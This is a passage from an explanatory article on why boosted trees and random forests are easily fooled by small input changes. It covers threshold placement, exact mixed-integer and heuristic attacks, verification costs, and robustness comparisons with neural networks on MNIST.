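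They found the same pattern without a narrow layer when they increased weight decay, which reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used. The correlation rose from 0.14 at the weakest setting to 0.79 at the strongest, and they warn that ordinary regularisation may inadvertently create vulnerabilities. Melamed and colleagues had proved in 2023 that the same kind of regularisation makes a network less sensitive to changes at right angles to its data. Both findings can be right, because shrinking unused weights removes one weakness while squeezing the classes into fewer dimensions may add another. Neither paper measured the net effect on a full-sized image network.

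## Why can a tree ensemble be fooled when its output is flat almost everywhere?

Kantchelian and colleagues found boosted trees easier to fool than a neural network, even though a tree ensemble's gradient is zero for almost every input. The gradient argument for linear models and neural networks therefore doesn't apply to tree ensembles. In a nearly linear model, an input's distance to the decision boundary is about $|f(x)| / \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert$. Applying this formula to a tree ensemble would mean dividing by zero, which would put the boundary infinitely far away.

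### Flat pieces and sudden jumps

A zero gradient means only that the output stays the same under changes too small to reach a threshold. Suppose a tree with one split outputs −1 when a feature is below 0.30 and +1 otherwise. The gradient is zero at both 0.31 and 0.90, but the feature has to drop by just over 0.01 to change the output in the first case and by just over 0.60 in the second. The gradient doesn't show how far away the threshold is or how much the output jumps there.

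A failed gradient-based attack can make a tree ensemble look more robust than it is. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) trained boosted trees to detect phishing, using the XGBoost software package. The model's accuracy was 0.981 without an attack. They then measured its average accuracy under two attacks, with perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. ZOO estimates the gradient by nudging each feature and recording how the loss changes. Most nudges left the loss unchanged, and the average accuracy was 0.980. Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that raise the loss, reduced the average to 0.362.

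ZOO failed even though it used about 980 queries per input at each budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack. In a separate test, raising its number of steps from 20 to 200 made no difference. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap between the two attacks was larger than 0.55 on three of the four datasets and was 0.51 on the fourth. This is unintended gradient masking that is inherent to the model.

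The jumps can also be steep. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for places where a small, steady increase in one feature makes the output jump one way and then back. In an XGBoost model for breast cancer, the search found a tiny range of one measurement, the average number of concave points in a cell's outline, in which the predicted likelihood of malignancy drops sharply and then recovers. Three oncologists confirmed that this makes no medical sense. The example shows how abruptly a sum of trees can change, but it doesn't show that real patients fall into such gaps, because the search chose the values at which the other measurements were fixed. An ordinary feed-forward network has no jumps of this kind, although its output can be very steep.

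How easily a tree ensemble can be fooled therefore depends on how close its thresholds are to the inputs and how much crossing them shifts the output in the attacker's favor.

### Training ignores the distance to a threshold

A tree-building algorithm chooses each split by trying many features and thresholds and scoring how well each one divides the training examples. In XGBoost, the score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{G_L^2}{H_L+\lambda} + \frac{G_R^2}{H_R+\lambda} - \frac{(G_L+G_R)^2}{H_L+H_R+\lambda}\right] - \gamma .$$

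$G_L$ and $H_L$ are the sums of the first and second derivatives of the loss over the examples that go left, $G_R$ and $H_R$ are the same sums for those that go right, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are constants that discourage complicated trees. The feature values affect the score only by determining which side each example goes to. The same is true of older scores such as information gain, which are calculated from the number of examples of each class on each side.

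Suppose a feature has the values 0.10 and 0.12 in one class and 0.13 and 0.90 in the other. Any threshold between 0.12 and 0.13 separates the classes perfectly and gets the same score. If the algorithm picks the midpoint, 0.125, two of the four examples are only 0.005 from the threshold. A second feature might separate the same examples with a gap of 0.6, but its score would be no higher. If splitting on the second feature misclassified even one example, the algorithm would choose the first.

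*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this choice with ten points in two dimensions. A horizontal split classifies eight of them correctly, for an accuracy of 0.8. But an attacker can push any of those eight across the line, and the other two are already wrong, so the worst-case accuracy is 0. A vertical split classifies only seven correctly, but all seven are too far from the line to be pushed across, so its accuracy is 0.7 with or without an attack. Standard training selects the horizontal split.

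Chen and colleagues compare the two features to the robust and non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. The comparison is easier to see in a tree than in a network, because each split tests one named feature against one threshold.

Tests on real data show that a single decision tree can be fragile. *Transferability in Machine Learning* showed in 2016 that an attacker can fool a tree by finding a nearby leaf with a different class and changing the features tested on the way to it. Chen and colleagues used an exact attack on three small datasets, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. The smallest change that fooled the tree averaged 0.173 in L-infinity distance for breast cancer, 0.096 for radar signals and 0.060 for diabetes. The diabetes data have only eight features, so the tree's weakness there can't come from thousands of tiny changes adding up.

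Some inputs are close to a threshold because the classes really do meet there. Chandra and colleagues tried to separate these cases from the others in a published tree ensemble for another dataset. A verification tool searched near 2,200 test inputs and found 258 cases where a small perturbation changed the answer. In 35 of them, nearby training examples had different labels, so a change of answer was to be expected. In 137, more than half, all the nearby training examples had the same label, so the training data gave no reason for a boundary there. The remaining 86 had too few training examples nearby to tell.

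### Where the thresholds are on handwritten digits

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, examined the thresholds of boosted trees trained to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, the task Kantchelian and colleagues used. Almost all the thresholds were very close to 0 or 1. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, so most pixels were close to any threshold at their end of the range.

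Small changes can fool a tree ensemble probably because of how its trees choose splits. MNIST pixel values are multiples of 1/255. For a pixel near the edge of a digit, the most useful split may be between no ink and any ink. The threshold then falls between 0 and the smallest non-zero value in the training images. If that value is 1/255, the midpoint is about 0.002, and an attacker can turn "no ink" into "ink" by making a black pixel imperceptibly lighter. A threshold of 0.5 would split the images in almost the same way and be much harder to cross, but it would put a few faint pixels on the other side, which can lower the split's score.

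Andriushchenko and Hein say only that these thresholds suggest the model's decisions might be easy to flip. Their caution is justified, because a histogram counts the thresholds in the whole model and doesn't show how many an attacker must cross on a given image. The model misclassified 0.4% of clean test images, and L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3 raised the error to 89.6%. This shows that the model was fragile but doesn't prove that the thresholds were the cause.

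Changing how training picks splits is a better test. When Chen and colleagues made split selection account for distance, the average minimal perturbation on the same task rose from 0.064 to 0.315. They also allowed slightly deeper trees, but a fivefold increase is hard to explain by depth. The result is strong evidence that threshold placement matters.

### How small flips add up

An attacker usually has to change the output of more than one tree in an ensemble. The simplest case is an ensemble of boosted stumps, which are trees with a single split. Stump $t$ compares one feature with a threshold and contributes $s_t(x) = u_t$ if the feature is below the threshold and $s_t(x) = v_t$ if it isn't, where $u_t$ and $v_t$ are constants. The ensemble's score is the sum $F(x) = s_1(x) + \dots + s_T(x)$.

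Now group the stumps by the feature they test. All the stumps that test feature $k$ add up to a staircase function $g_k(x_k)$ of that feature alone, and the whole score is $F(x) = g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_n(x_n)$. With the correct label $y$ written as 1 or −1, the attacker wants to make $yF$ as small as possible. Under an L-infinity budget, each change $\delta_k$ can be anything from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, whatever happens to the other features, and $\delta_k$ affects only $g_k$. The attacker can therefore solve the problem one feature at a time:

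$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} y F(x+\delta) \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \; \min_{|\delta_k| \le \epsilon} y\, g_k(x_k + \delta_k) .$$

Each of the smaller problems is easy because a step function has only a few steps within the attacker's reach, so the attacker can check them all. This finds the exact worst case, which a weak attack could miss.

Write $D_k$ for the largest drop in $yF$ that the attacker can cause through feature $k$. The worst-case score is then

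$$yF(x) - (D_1 + \dots + D_n) .$$

A linear model has the same structure, with $g_k(x_k) = w_k x_k$. The largest drop in each term is $D_k = \epsilon |w_k|$, and the drops add up to $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, the quantity that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain why linear models are vulnerable. The part of their argument about many small effects adding up therefore applies to any score that is a sum of separate functions of the features.

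However, each drop $D_k$ in a linear model grows steadily with the budget and is the same for every input. In a stump ensemble, the drop is zero until the budget is large enough to move the feature across a harmful threshold, then jumps to the full height of the step. It also varies between inputs, because some are closer to the thresholds than others.

### A worked example with 200 stumps

Suppose 200 stumps each test a different pixel and add 0.05 or −0.05 to the score. On one image, 130 stumps add 0.05, which favors the correct class, and 70 add −0.05, so the score is (130 − 70) × 0.05 = 3.

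Flipping a vote changes the score by 0.1. After 30 flips, the score is zero, and one more makes it −0.1. The attacker therefore needs to flip 31 of the 130 correct votes, fewer than a quarter. If the pixels behind 31 of those votes are within 0.01 of their thresholds, an L-infinity change of 0.01 is enough to reverse the answer.

A linear model with the same 200 pixels, weights of 0.05 or −0.05, and the same score of 3 is harder to fool. Its absolute weights sum to 10, so the attacker has to change each pixel by 0.3, thirty times as much as with the stumps. A stump's output is flat over most of its input range, but a step of 0.01 across the threshold changes it by 0.1. The same step in one pixel changes the linear model's output by 0.0005, which is 1/200 as much.

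Flatness does protect a model when the flat regions extend far enough around the data. For example, if every pixel were 0 or 1 and every threshold were 0.5, no pixel change smaller than 0.5 would flip a vote, and the stump ensemble would be more robust than the linear model.

Random noise lowers the score on average here, because there are more correct votes to lose, whereas in a linear model random changes mostly cancel out. Suppose moving pixels by 0.01 can flip 40 of the 130 correct votes and 22 of the 70 wrong ones. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel moves up or down, about half of each group flips, so the correct class loses about 20 votes and gains 11, and the score falls to about 2.1. The score typically varies by only about 0.4 around that average, so noise almost never changes the answer. An attacker who flips all 40 correct votes and leaves the other 22 alone lowers the score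 to −1.

### From stumps to deeper trees

Real stump ensembles with standard training are very fragile on some datasets. These are the exact results from Andriushchenko and Hein:

| Task | Features | Budget (L-infinity) | Clean test error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 784 | 0.3 | 1.7% | 99.9% |
| Sandals and sneakers | 784 | 0.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| RNA sequences | 8 | 0.025 | 4.7% | 42.8% |
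| Two kinds of road sign | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.1% | 9.9% |

The budgets differ, so the rows don't rank the tasks by difficulty. But the RNA model, with only eight features, failed on more than four in ten inputs, while the road-sign model was fairly robust with 3,072 features and a slightly larger budget. The number of features alone therefore doesn't determine how fragile a stump ensemble is.

With deeper trees, the attacker can't treat each feature separately, because a leaf depends on several features at once. Two trees may also require opposite changes. One might give a lower score if a pixel rises above 0.40, and another if the same pixel falls below 0.38. The attacker can't have both. Adding up the worst leaf that the attacker can reach in each tree therefore gives only a limit on the damage:

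$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_t y f_t(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \sum_t \; \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} y f_t(x+\delta) .$$

The gap between the upper limit on the error and the true error shows how much conflicts between trees hinder the attacker. For the standard depth-4 trees on 2s and 6s, the limit is 100% and the true error is 89.6%, so conflicts protect about a tenth of the images. On sandals and sneakers, the figures are 99.9% and 99.8%, so conflicts protect almost none. Flips provably add up for stumps, and these results support the inference that they also do for deeper trees.

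Deeper trees didn't solve the problem on the digits either. With a budget of 0.3, the robust test error was 100% for trees of depth 2 and 95.1% for trees of depth 8.

Chen and colleagues also measured L1 distance, which adds up the changes to all pixels, and found that the average minimal perturbation for boosted trees on 2s and 6s was 0.72. That is less than the change from turning one pixel from black to white. The trees' apparent fragility is therefore not just a result of using an L-infinity budget, which lets the attacker change every pixel as much as any single one. The attacker needs to flip only a few split decisions, or can flip them with very small changes, and either would fit with thresholds close to the data.

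### Why averaging doesn't cure it

A random forest has the same weakness, even though it averages its trees instead of adding them up as boosting does. An average is the sum divided by the number of trees, and dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the score. If the 200 stumps in the example were a forest that decided by majority vote, the same 31 flips would reverse its answer.

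Averaging helps on ordinary inputs because different trees make different mistakes, which partly cancel. An attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the whole forest, so its effects need not cancel. Using different features in different trees doesn't help much in L-infinity distance either. If one tree depends on pixel 100 and another on pixel 500, the attacker can change both by the same amount without increasing the distance. Diversity protects the forest when fooling different trees requires opposite changes to the same feature, or when changing more features increases the distance, as in L0 and L1.

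Chen and colleagues' results fit this account. They ran the same exact attack on standard trees of all three kinds and averaged the minimal L-infinity perturbations:

| Dataset | Single tree | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.173 | 0.201 (4 trees) | 0.244 (60 trees) |
| Diabetes | 0.060 | 0.047 (20 trees) | 0.072 (60 trees) |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | not tested | 0.064 (1,000 trees) | 0.121 (1,000 trees) |

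The forest was the most robust in every row, and fooling it on the digits took perturbations almost twice as large as those for boosted trees. Averaging can therefore help somewhat, but on diabetes, going from one tree to sixty raised the distance by only 0.012. The digit forest was also less accurate than the boosted trees, at 98.3% compared with 99.8%, so the two models differed in more than how they combined their trees.

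On larger datasets, the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example can be very small for forests. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) reports exact average distances of 0.009 for all ten MNIST digits, just over two brightness levels in an 8-bit image, and 0.002 for a set of spam web pages. In Kantchelian and colleagues' comparison, a forest of 80 trees had an error rate of only 0.20% but ranked at the bottom for robustness, along with boosted trees, under all four distance measures.

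More recent results don't show a consistent advantage for forests. Under Square Attack, Rajhans and Khawarev's forest had an average accuracy of 0.793 on phishing, far above the 0.362 for boosted trees. On one set of network traffic, the forest did worse, with 0.184 against 0.299 for boosted trees. On the other two datasets, the forest was ahead by only about 0.02 and 0.05, differences that mean little because Square Attack is a best-effort attack and each result comes from one run.

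Adding more trees to a boosted model has no consistent effect either. Chen and colleagues ran a best-effort attack on standard models as they grew from 20 trees to 200. The average perturbation the attack found rose from 0.033 to 0.072 on MNIST but fell from 0.066 to 0.055 on a dataset of forest cover types. This may be because each new tree adds thresholds for the attacker to cross but also makes each existing vote a smaller part of the total.

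Averaging has the same limits for neural networks. It should remove adversarial examples that come only from the quirks of individual models, but the twelve networks in Goodfellow and colleagues' ensemble evidently shared most of their weaknesses. The ensemble's error rate was 87.9% on adversarial examples designed to fool a single member, almost as high as the 91.1% on examples designed to fool the whole ensemble.

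Trees that differ enough may share fewer weaknesses. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) compared many trees that fit the same data about equally well. Adversarial examples built against the best tree fooled trees with similar predictions more often than trees with different ones. A varied forest could therefore be harder to fool for an attacker who has seen only one of its trees. That experiment didn't attack a whole forest at once. An attacker who can do so needs only one perturbation that exploits enough weaknesses together, even if those weaknesses differ from tree to tree.

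## How is the smallest change that fools a tree ensemble found?

A tree ensemble's thresholds cut the input space into finitely many boxes. The score is constant inside each box, so an attacker has to move the input into a box with the other answer, and the size of the smallest change is the distance to the nearest such box. The closest point in any one box is easy to find, because each feature is either already within the box's range or has to move to the nearest edge of it.

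Suppose a model has two features and adds up three trees:

- Tree 1 gives −1 if $x_1$ is below 0.5, and +0.8 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives +1 if $x_2$ is below 0.6, and −0.5 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives +0.5 if $x_1$ is at least 0.45 and $x_2$ is below 0.6, and −0.5 otherwise.

The three thresholds make six boxes, with these scores:

| | $x_1$ below 0.45 | $x_1$ from 0.45 to 0.5 | $x_1$ at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
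| $x_2$ at least 0.6 | −2 | −2 | −0.2 |
| $x_2$ below 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The input (0.4, 0.7) is in the top left box and scores −2. Changing $x_1$ alone raises the score to −0.2 at best, and changing $x_2$ alone raises it to −0.5, so the attacker must change both to reverse the answer. The nearest box with a positive score is the one that scores 0.5. To reach it, the attacker moves $x_1$ by 0.05 and $x_2$ by just over 0.1, an L1 distance of 0.15 and an L2 distance of about 0.112.

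With six boxes, the attacker can check them all. But a feature with $k$ thresholds has $k+1$ ranges, and every range of one feature combines with every range of the others. With 784 pixels and one threshold each, there are $2^{784}$ boxes, or about $10^{236}$.

### Why no known method is fast on every ensemble

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change that fools a tree ensemble is NP-complete. No known method solves every case in a reasonable (polynomial) time, and one that did could also be used to solve many other famous problems in polynomial time.

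Their proof shows that a tree ensemble can encode 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to choose true or false for every letter so that all the clauses hold. Each letter becomes a feature, with a value above 0.5 standing for "true", and each clause becomes a tree that tests its three features in turn. The example clause fails only when A is false, B is true and C is false. The leaf reached in that case gives $-m$, where $m$ is the number of clauses, and all the other leaves give +1.

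An input that satisfies every clause scores $m$, while one that breaks at least one clause scores at most $-m + (m-1) = -1$, so finding an input with a positive score solves the puzzle. The proof doesn't involve distance, so it can be hard to find any input with the other answer, let alone the nearest one.

Trees trained on data don't usually encode logic puzzles, and for some kinds of model the smallest change is always easy to find. For a single tree, the attacker can measure the distance to every leaf. For boosted stumps in L-infinity distance, the attacker can treat each feature separately. In L0, every changed feature counts the same, so the attacker changes the features with the largest effects first.

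Under an L1 or L2 limit, the problem is hard even for ensembles of stumps, because flipping different stumps uses different amounts of a shared budget. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), shows this for L1 by building an ensemble with one stump for each number in a list. Flipping a stump uses an amount of the budget almost exactly equal to its number and raises the score by that number. The budget and the score needed both equal a target, so the attack works only if some of the numbers add up to exactly that target. Finding such a subset is another NP-hard problem.

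### The mixed-integer program

In their exact attack, Kantchelian and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program and run a general-purpose solver on it. Some of the program's variables must be 0 or 1, and the solver minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints.

Each distinct threshold test gets a variable that is 1 if the test is true. In the example, $p_1$ stands for "$x_1$ is below 0.45", $p_2$ for "$x_1$ is below 0.5" and $p_3$ for "$x_2$ is below 0.6". Each leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 if the altered input reaches that leaf. Call them $a_1, a_2$ for tree 1, $b_1, b_2$ for tree 2, and $c_1, c_2, c_3$ for tree 3, which tests $x_1$ first. For the smallest L1 change, the whole program is

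$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & 0.1 - 0.05p_1 - 0.05p_2 + 0.1p_3 \\
\text{subject to}\quad & p_1 \le p_2 \\
& a_1 + a_2 = 1, \quad a_1 = p_2 \\
& b_1 + b_2 = 1, \quad b_1 = p_3 \\
& c_1 + c_2 + c_3 = 1, \quad c_1 = p_1, \quad c_2 \le p_3 \le 1 - c_3 \\
& -a_1 + 0.8a_2 + b_1 - 0.5b_2 - 0.5c_1 + 0.5c_2 - 0.5c_3 \ge 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The constraint $p_1 \le p_2$ keeps the tests consistent, since a value below 0.45 is also below 0.5. The next three lines make the input reach exactly one leaf in each tree, and that leaf must agree with the tests on the path to it. For example, $c_2 \le p_3$ means the input can't reach the +0.5 leaf of tree 3 unless $x_2$ is below 0.6. The last line adds up the leaf values and requires the answer to change.

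The first line expresses the distance in terms of the tests. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both 1, $x_1$ can stay at 0.4 and adds nothing. If only $p_2$ is 1, $x_1$ has to move by 0.05, and if neither is 1, it has to move by 0.1. Setting $p_3$ to 1 adds another 0.1 to the distance. Since $x_2$ has to end up strictly below 0.6, the real program also adds a margin of 0.0001. The solution is $p_1 = 0$, $p_2 = 1$, $p_3 = 1$, with a distance of 0.15.

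The program can minimise other distances if its objective is changed. For L0, the objective is $1 - p_1 + p_3$, which counts the features that change. For L2, the program uses squared distances. For L-infinity, it adds a variable $b$, requires every feature's change to be at most $b$, and minimises $b$.

The program can also include rules about which inputs are possible. If a form has five boxes and an applicant must tick exactly one, a single equation stops the attacker from ticking two.

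The solver first allows fractions where the program requires 0 or 1, which quickly gives a lower limit on the distance. It then sets the variables to 0 or 1 one at a time, with a branch for each value, and drops any branch whose lower limit is at least the shortest distance found so far. When no branches remain, the best solution found is provably the minimum. The program's size grows in proportion to the model's, but the number of branches can grow much faster.

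### Greedy search by symbolic prediction

Kantchelian and colleagues also describe a faster, best-effort attack that aims to change as few features as possible. At each step, it changes the one feature that moves the score furthest towards the other answer, and it stops when the answer changes.

Symbolic prediction finds the best change to a single feature while visiting each node of each tree at most once. Trying every threshold of every feature and running each altered input through all the trees would take too long with a thousand trees. Symbolic prediction instead follows both branches of each split and tracks the feature values an input would need to reach each one. It abandons any branch that would require changing two features. At each leaf it reaches, it records which feature must change, the range that feature must move into, and the leaf's value. It then adds up the leaf values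 across the trees for each possible change to find the best one.

From (0.4, 0.7), the search finds that moving $x_1$ to 0.5 gains 1.8 in tree 1 and that moving $x_2$ below 0.6 gains 1.5 in tree 2. It discards the +0.5 leaf of tree 3 because reaching it requires both moves. It therefore moves $x_1$ by 0.1, which raises the score to −0.2. In the next step it moves $x_2$ below 0.6, which now changes the outputs of both tree 2 and tree 3, and the score rises to 2.3.

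The attack succeeds but moves $x_1$ twice as far as necessary, so the L1 distance is 0.20 instead of 0.15 and the L2 distance is about 0.141 instead of 0.112. The result is optimal in L0, the distance the attack was designed for, because any successful attack has to change both features. It is also optimal in L-infinity, because $x_2$ has to move by just over 0.1 anyway.

### Searching over leaves

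*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* starts instead from an input that the model already misclassifies, usually one far from the original. It then moves that input closer to the original while keeping it misclassified.

The attack represents an input by the leaf it reaches in each tree. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, and an input can reach a set of leaves only if their boxes overlap. At each step, the attack considers switching one tree to another leaf whose box overlaps those of the other trees. Among the switches that keep the ensemble's answer wrong, it picks the one that brings the input closest to the original. The attack is fast because it only has to examine the trees whose box edges stop the input from moving closer to the original.

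In the example, the attack could start where the greedy search ended, in the box that scores 2.3. Switching tree 1 to its −1 leaf lets $x_1$ fall back to 0.45. The score is then 0.5, so the answer is still wrong, and the attack has found the smallest change that fools the ensemble.

On larger models, the search can still get stuck when the only improvement requires switching several trees at once. To reduce this risk, it starts from 20 random points and adds random changes when it stops improving.

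On boosted trees that classify all ten MNIST digits, with 200 trees per digit, the approximate method took 0.24 seconds per image, compared with 375 seconds for the exact program. The perturbations it found were on average about twice the minimum size. On HIGGS, a large particle-physics dataset, its average perturbation size matched the exact average to three decimal places, and it took 0.04 seconds per input, compared with 52 minutes for the exact program.

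### Attacks that see only the model's answers

An attacker without access to the trees can still query the model with SignOPT or HopSkipJump, which need only the predicted label. Both start from a misclassified input and move along the decision boundary towards the original. This works on a smooth boundary, but a tree ensemble's boundary is made of flat faces that meet at right angles. An attack can reach a corner where every small step along the boundary leads further from the original, even though a much closer adversarial example lies past the corner.

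Cube, an attack by Andriushchenko and Hein, uses the model's score. It moves a few randomly chosen features to the edge of the budget and keeps the change if the score for the correct class falls. The leaf-attack paper compared all of these methods on boosted trees with standard training. The figures are the average L-infinity perturbations they found:

| Dataset | Exact | Leaf-based | Cube | HopSkipJump | SignOPT |
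|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.530 | 0.256 | 0.258 |
| Diabetes | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.143 | 0.277 | 0.480 |
| All ten digits | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 0.195 |
| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.009 |

The error varies too much between datasets for any fixed correction to turn a best-effort result into an estimate of the true distance. SignOPT overestimates the minimum by 16% on breast cancer and by a factor of about 14 on the ten digits. Cube does much better than SignOPT on the digits but much worse on breast cancer. The exact figures for the ten digits and HIGGS cover only 50 inputs each.

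A weak attack can even make a model look less robust after a change that made it more robust. Rajhans and Khawarev tried to harden their boosted trees by adding adversarial examples from Square Attack to the training data. Accuracy under ZOO, which had barely affected the original model, then dropped from 0.977 to 0.928. They think the added examples smoothed the model and gave ZOO a usable gradient, so the drop alone doesn't show that the hardening made the model worse.

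### How large a model can exact methods handle?

The 2016 program was still the most common way to check tree ensembles when Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) timed it in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*. They compared it with Veritas, a heuristic search that looks for the most confident wrong answer within a fixed budget. On ten datasets, these were the times for up to 10,000 inputs:

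| Model | Exact program | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (50 trees) | 8 minutes to 3.7 hours | 6 seconds to 12 minutes |
| Random forest (25 trees for the exact program, 50 for Veritas) | 2.7 hours to more than 6 hours | 1 minute to 3 hours |

Cascioli and colleagues had reduced the forests to 25 trees, but the exact program still reached the six-hour limit on six of the ten datasets.

They also sped up the search. On handwritten digits and spam web pages, fewer than a tenth of the features changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples, so their method first varies only the most commonly changed features and runs the full search if that fails. This made the exact program 1.6 to 5.5 times faster on boosted trees. The faster method still finds an adversarial example within the budget whenever the full search would, but not always the nearest one.

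Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, ran the same program with SCIP, an open-source solver, on forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths from 3 to 9. The solving time rose steeply, perhaps exponentially, with both depth and the number of trees. In a second experiment, with tuned models, each check took 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, and boosted trees were about ten times faster to check than forests. Gerlach and colleagues doubt that model size alone explains the difference.

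The exact program can sometimes handle larger models. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) used it to check a forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 trees of depth 8, both trained to detect attacks in network traffic. The program let the attacker change only 42 of the 82 features and required counts to stay whole numbers. It searched for any evasion within the budget, which is easier than finding the nearest one. Across all runs, it found 55 evasions and left 49 cases undecided. At the larger budget, the forest's certified detection rate was therefore between 98.8% and 99.3%, and the XGBoost model's was between 99.3% and 99.7%.

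Undecided cases can make a result almost useless. Calzavara and colleagues gave SILVA, another exact checker, ten seconds per input on boosted trees for spam detection. At the largest attack budget, it could show only that the model was robust on between 61% and 98% of the inputs.

One solution is to train ensembles that are easy to check. Different trees may not use thresholds on the same feature that are less than twice the attacker's budget apart. An attacker can then use each feature against only one tree, so the trees never require conflicting changes. This makes an exact check possible in polynomial time when changes are measured in L-infinity distance. Checking 500 images of T-shirts and dresses took 4 seconds on such an ensemble, while SILVA took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. The restriction did not reduce accuracy in L-infinity distance, and reduced it by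 at most three percentage points in L0 and L1.

Solvers can also check rules that aren't tied to a particular input. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) tested four rules on an XGBoost model that predicts where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. One rule was that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. The model was 82.5% accurate, but the solver found a counterexample to each rule.

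### What this means for comparisons

Researchers can compute the smallest change that fools a model exactly for linear models and many tree ensembles, but they have only best-effort attacks for most neural networks and kernel machines. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked their neural networks and kernel machines with projected gradient descent in L1, L2 and L-infinity, and with a feature-by-feature search in L0. These attacks can all overestimate the smallest change.

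The error can be large enough to reverse a robustness ranking. On handwritten 2s and 6s, the true average distance for the standard boosted trees is 0.065, but SignOPT gives 0.480. That estimate would rank them as more robust than a version hardened by robust training, which has a distance of 0.313 under the exact attack.

The same error can favor tree ensembles when the smallest change is too hard to find. The solver needed more than a day for Kantchelian and colleagues' own hardened model, so they limited the search to an hour and reported the best perturbation found.

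A comparison with unequal attacks is still informative if the model that faced the weaker attack is the more fragile one. In Zaro's study, the neural networks faced only best-effort attacks, but at the larger budget their detection rates still fell to 18.7% and 66.7%, far below the trees' certified rates. The difference in attacks favoured the networks, so it can't explain why the trees did better. In Kantchelian and colleagues' comparison, the network did better than the trees, so part of its lead may come from facing a weaker attack.

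## Are tree ensembles more fragile than neural networks on images?

Tree ensembles were easier to fool than neural networks on handwritten digits in the 2016 benchmark by Kantchelian and colleagues and in two later studies that ran similar attacks on both kinds of model. All three studies used MNIST, so the ranking may not hold for other images.

### The 2016 benchmark

The task was to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, with 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images. Kantchelian and colleagues chose MNIST because researchers know it well and it has no labelling errors. Each pixel is also a separate feature that an attacker can change independently of the others, and a person can look at the altered images. They compared seven standard models:

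| Model | Design | Test error | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | one weight per pixel | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | one weight per pixel | 1.5% | exact |
| Boosted trees | 1,000 trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest | 80 trees, up to 22 levels deep | 0.20% | exact |
| Convex polytope machine | two groups of 30 weighted sums | 0.20% | exact |
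| Neural network | hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 tanh units | 0.25% | best-effort |
| SVM with an RBF kernel | $\gamma = 0.04$ | 0.25% | best-effort |

An error rate of 0.25% means five misclassified test images and 0.20% means four, so the five nonlinear models were about equally accurate. The two linear models each misclassified about 30 images.

The convex polytope machine is the least familiar of these models. It computes thirty weighted sums for each class, takes the largest in each group, and subtracts one from the other:

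$$f(x) = \max_{i \le 30}\,(u_i \cdot x + a_i) \;-\; \max_{j \le 30}\,(v_j \cdot x + b_j) .$$

This makes it equivalent to a shallow maxout network with one unit per class. It consists of linear pieces, so the solver that finds exact attacks on tree ensembles can also find them for this model.

Kantchelian and colleagues then picked 100 test images that every model classified correctly. For each model and each of the four distances, they searched for the smallest change to each image that reversed the model's classification.

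The two tree ensembles were the easiest models to fool under all four distances. They were easier to fool than even the logistic regressions, which made about six times as many errors on clean images. The RBF-SVM appeared hardest to fool, and the neural network and the convex polytope machine were about equally robust.

When Chen and colleagues later trained boosted trees on this task with the same number of trees, depth and step size, the exact minimal perturbation averaged 0.182 in L2 distance. Spread evenly over all 784 pixels, that would change each pixel by 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

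### Why the L1 penalty made logistic regression more brittle

The two logistic regressions had the same test error, but the one with the L1 penalty was much easier to fool because the two penalties distribute the weights differently.

An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Reducing a weight from 0.1 to 0 lowers that sum as much as reducing another from 2.5 to 2.4, so training sets many weights to exactly zero. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Reducing 2.5 to 2.4 lowers that sum by 0.49, while reducing 0.1 to 0 lowers it by only 0.01, so training prefers many small weights to a few large ones. Because neighbouring pixels in a digit carry much the same information, training with an L1 penalty tends to use only one of them, while training with an L2 penalty spreads the weight among them.

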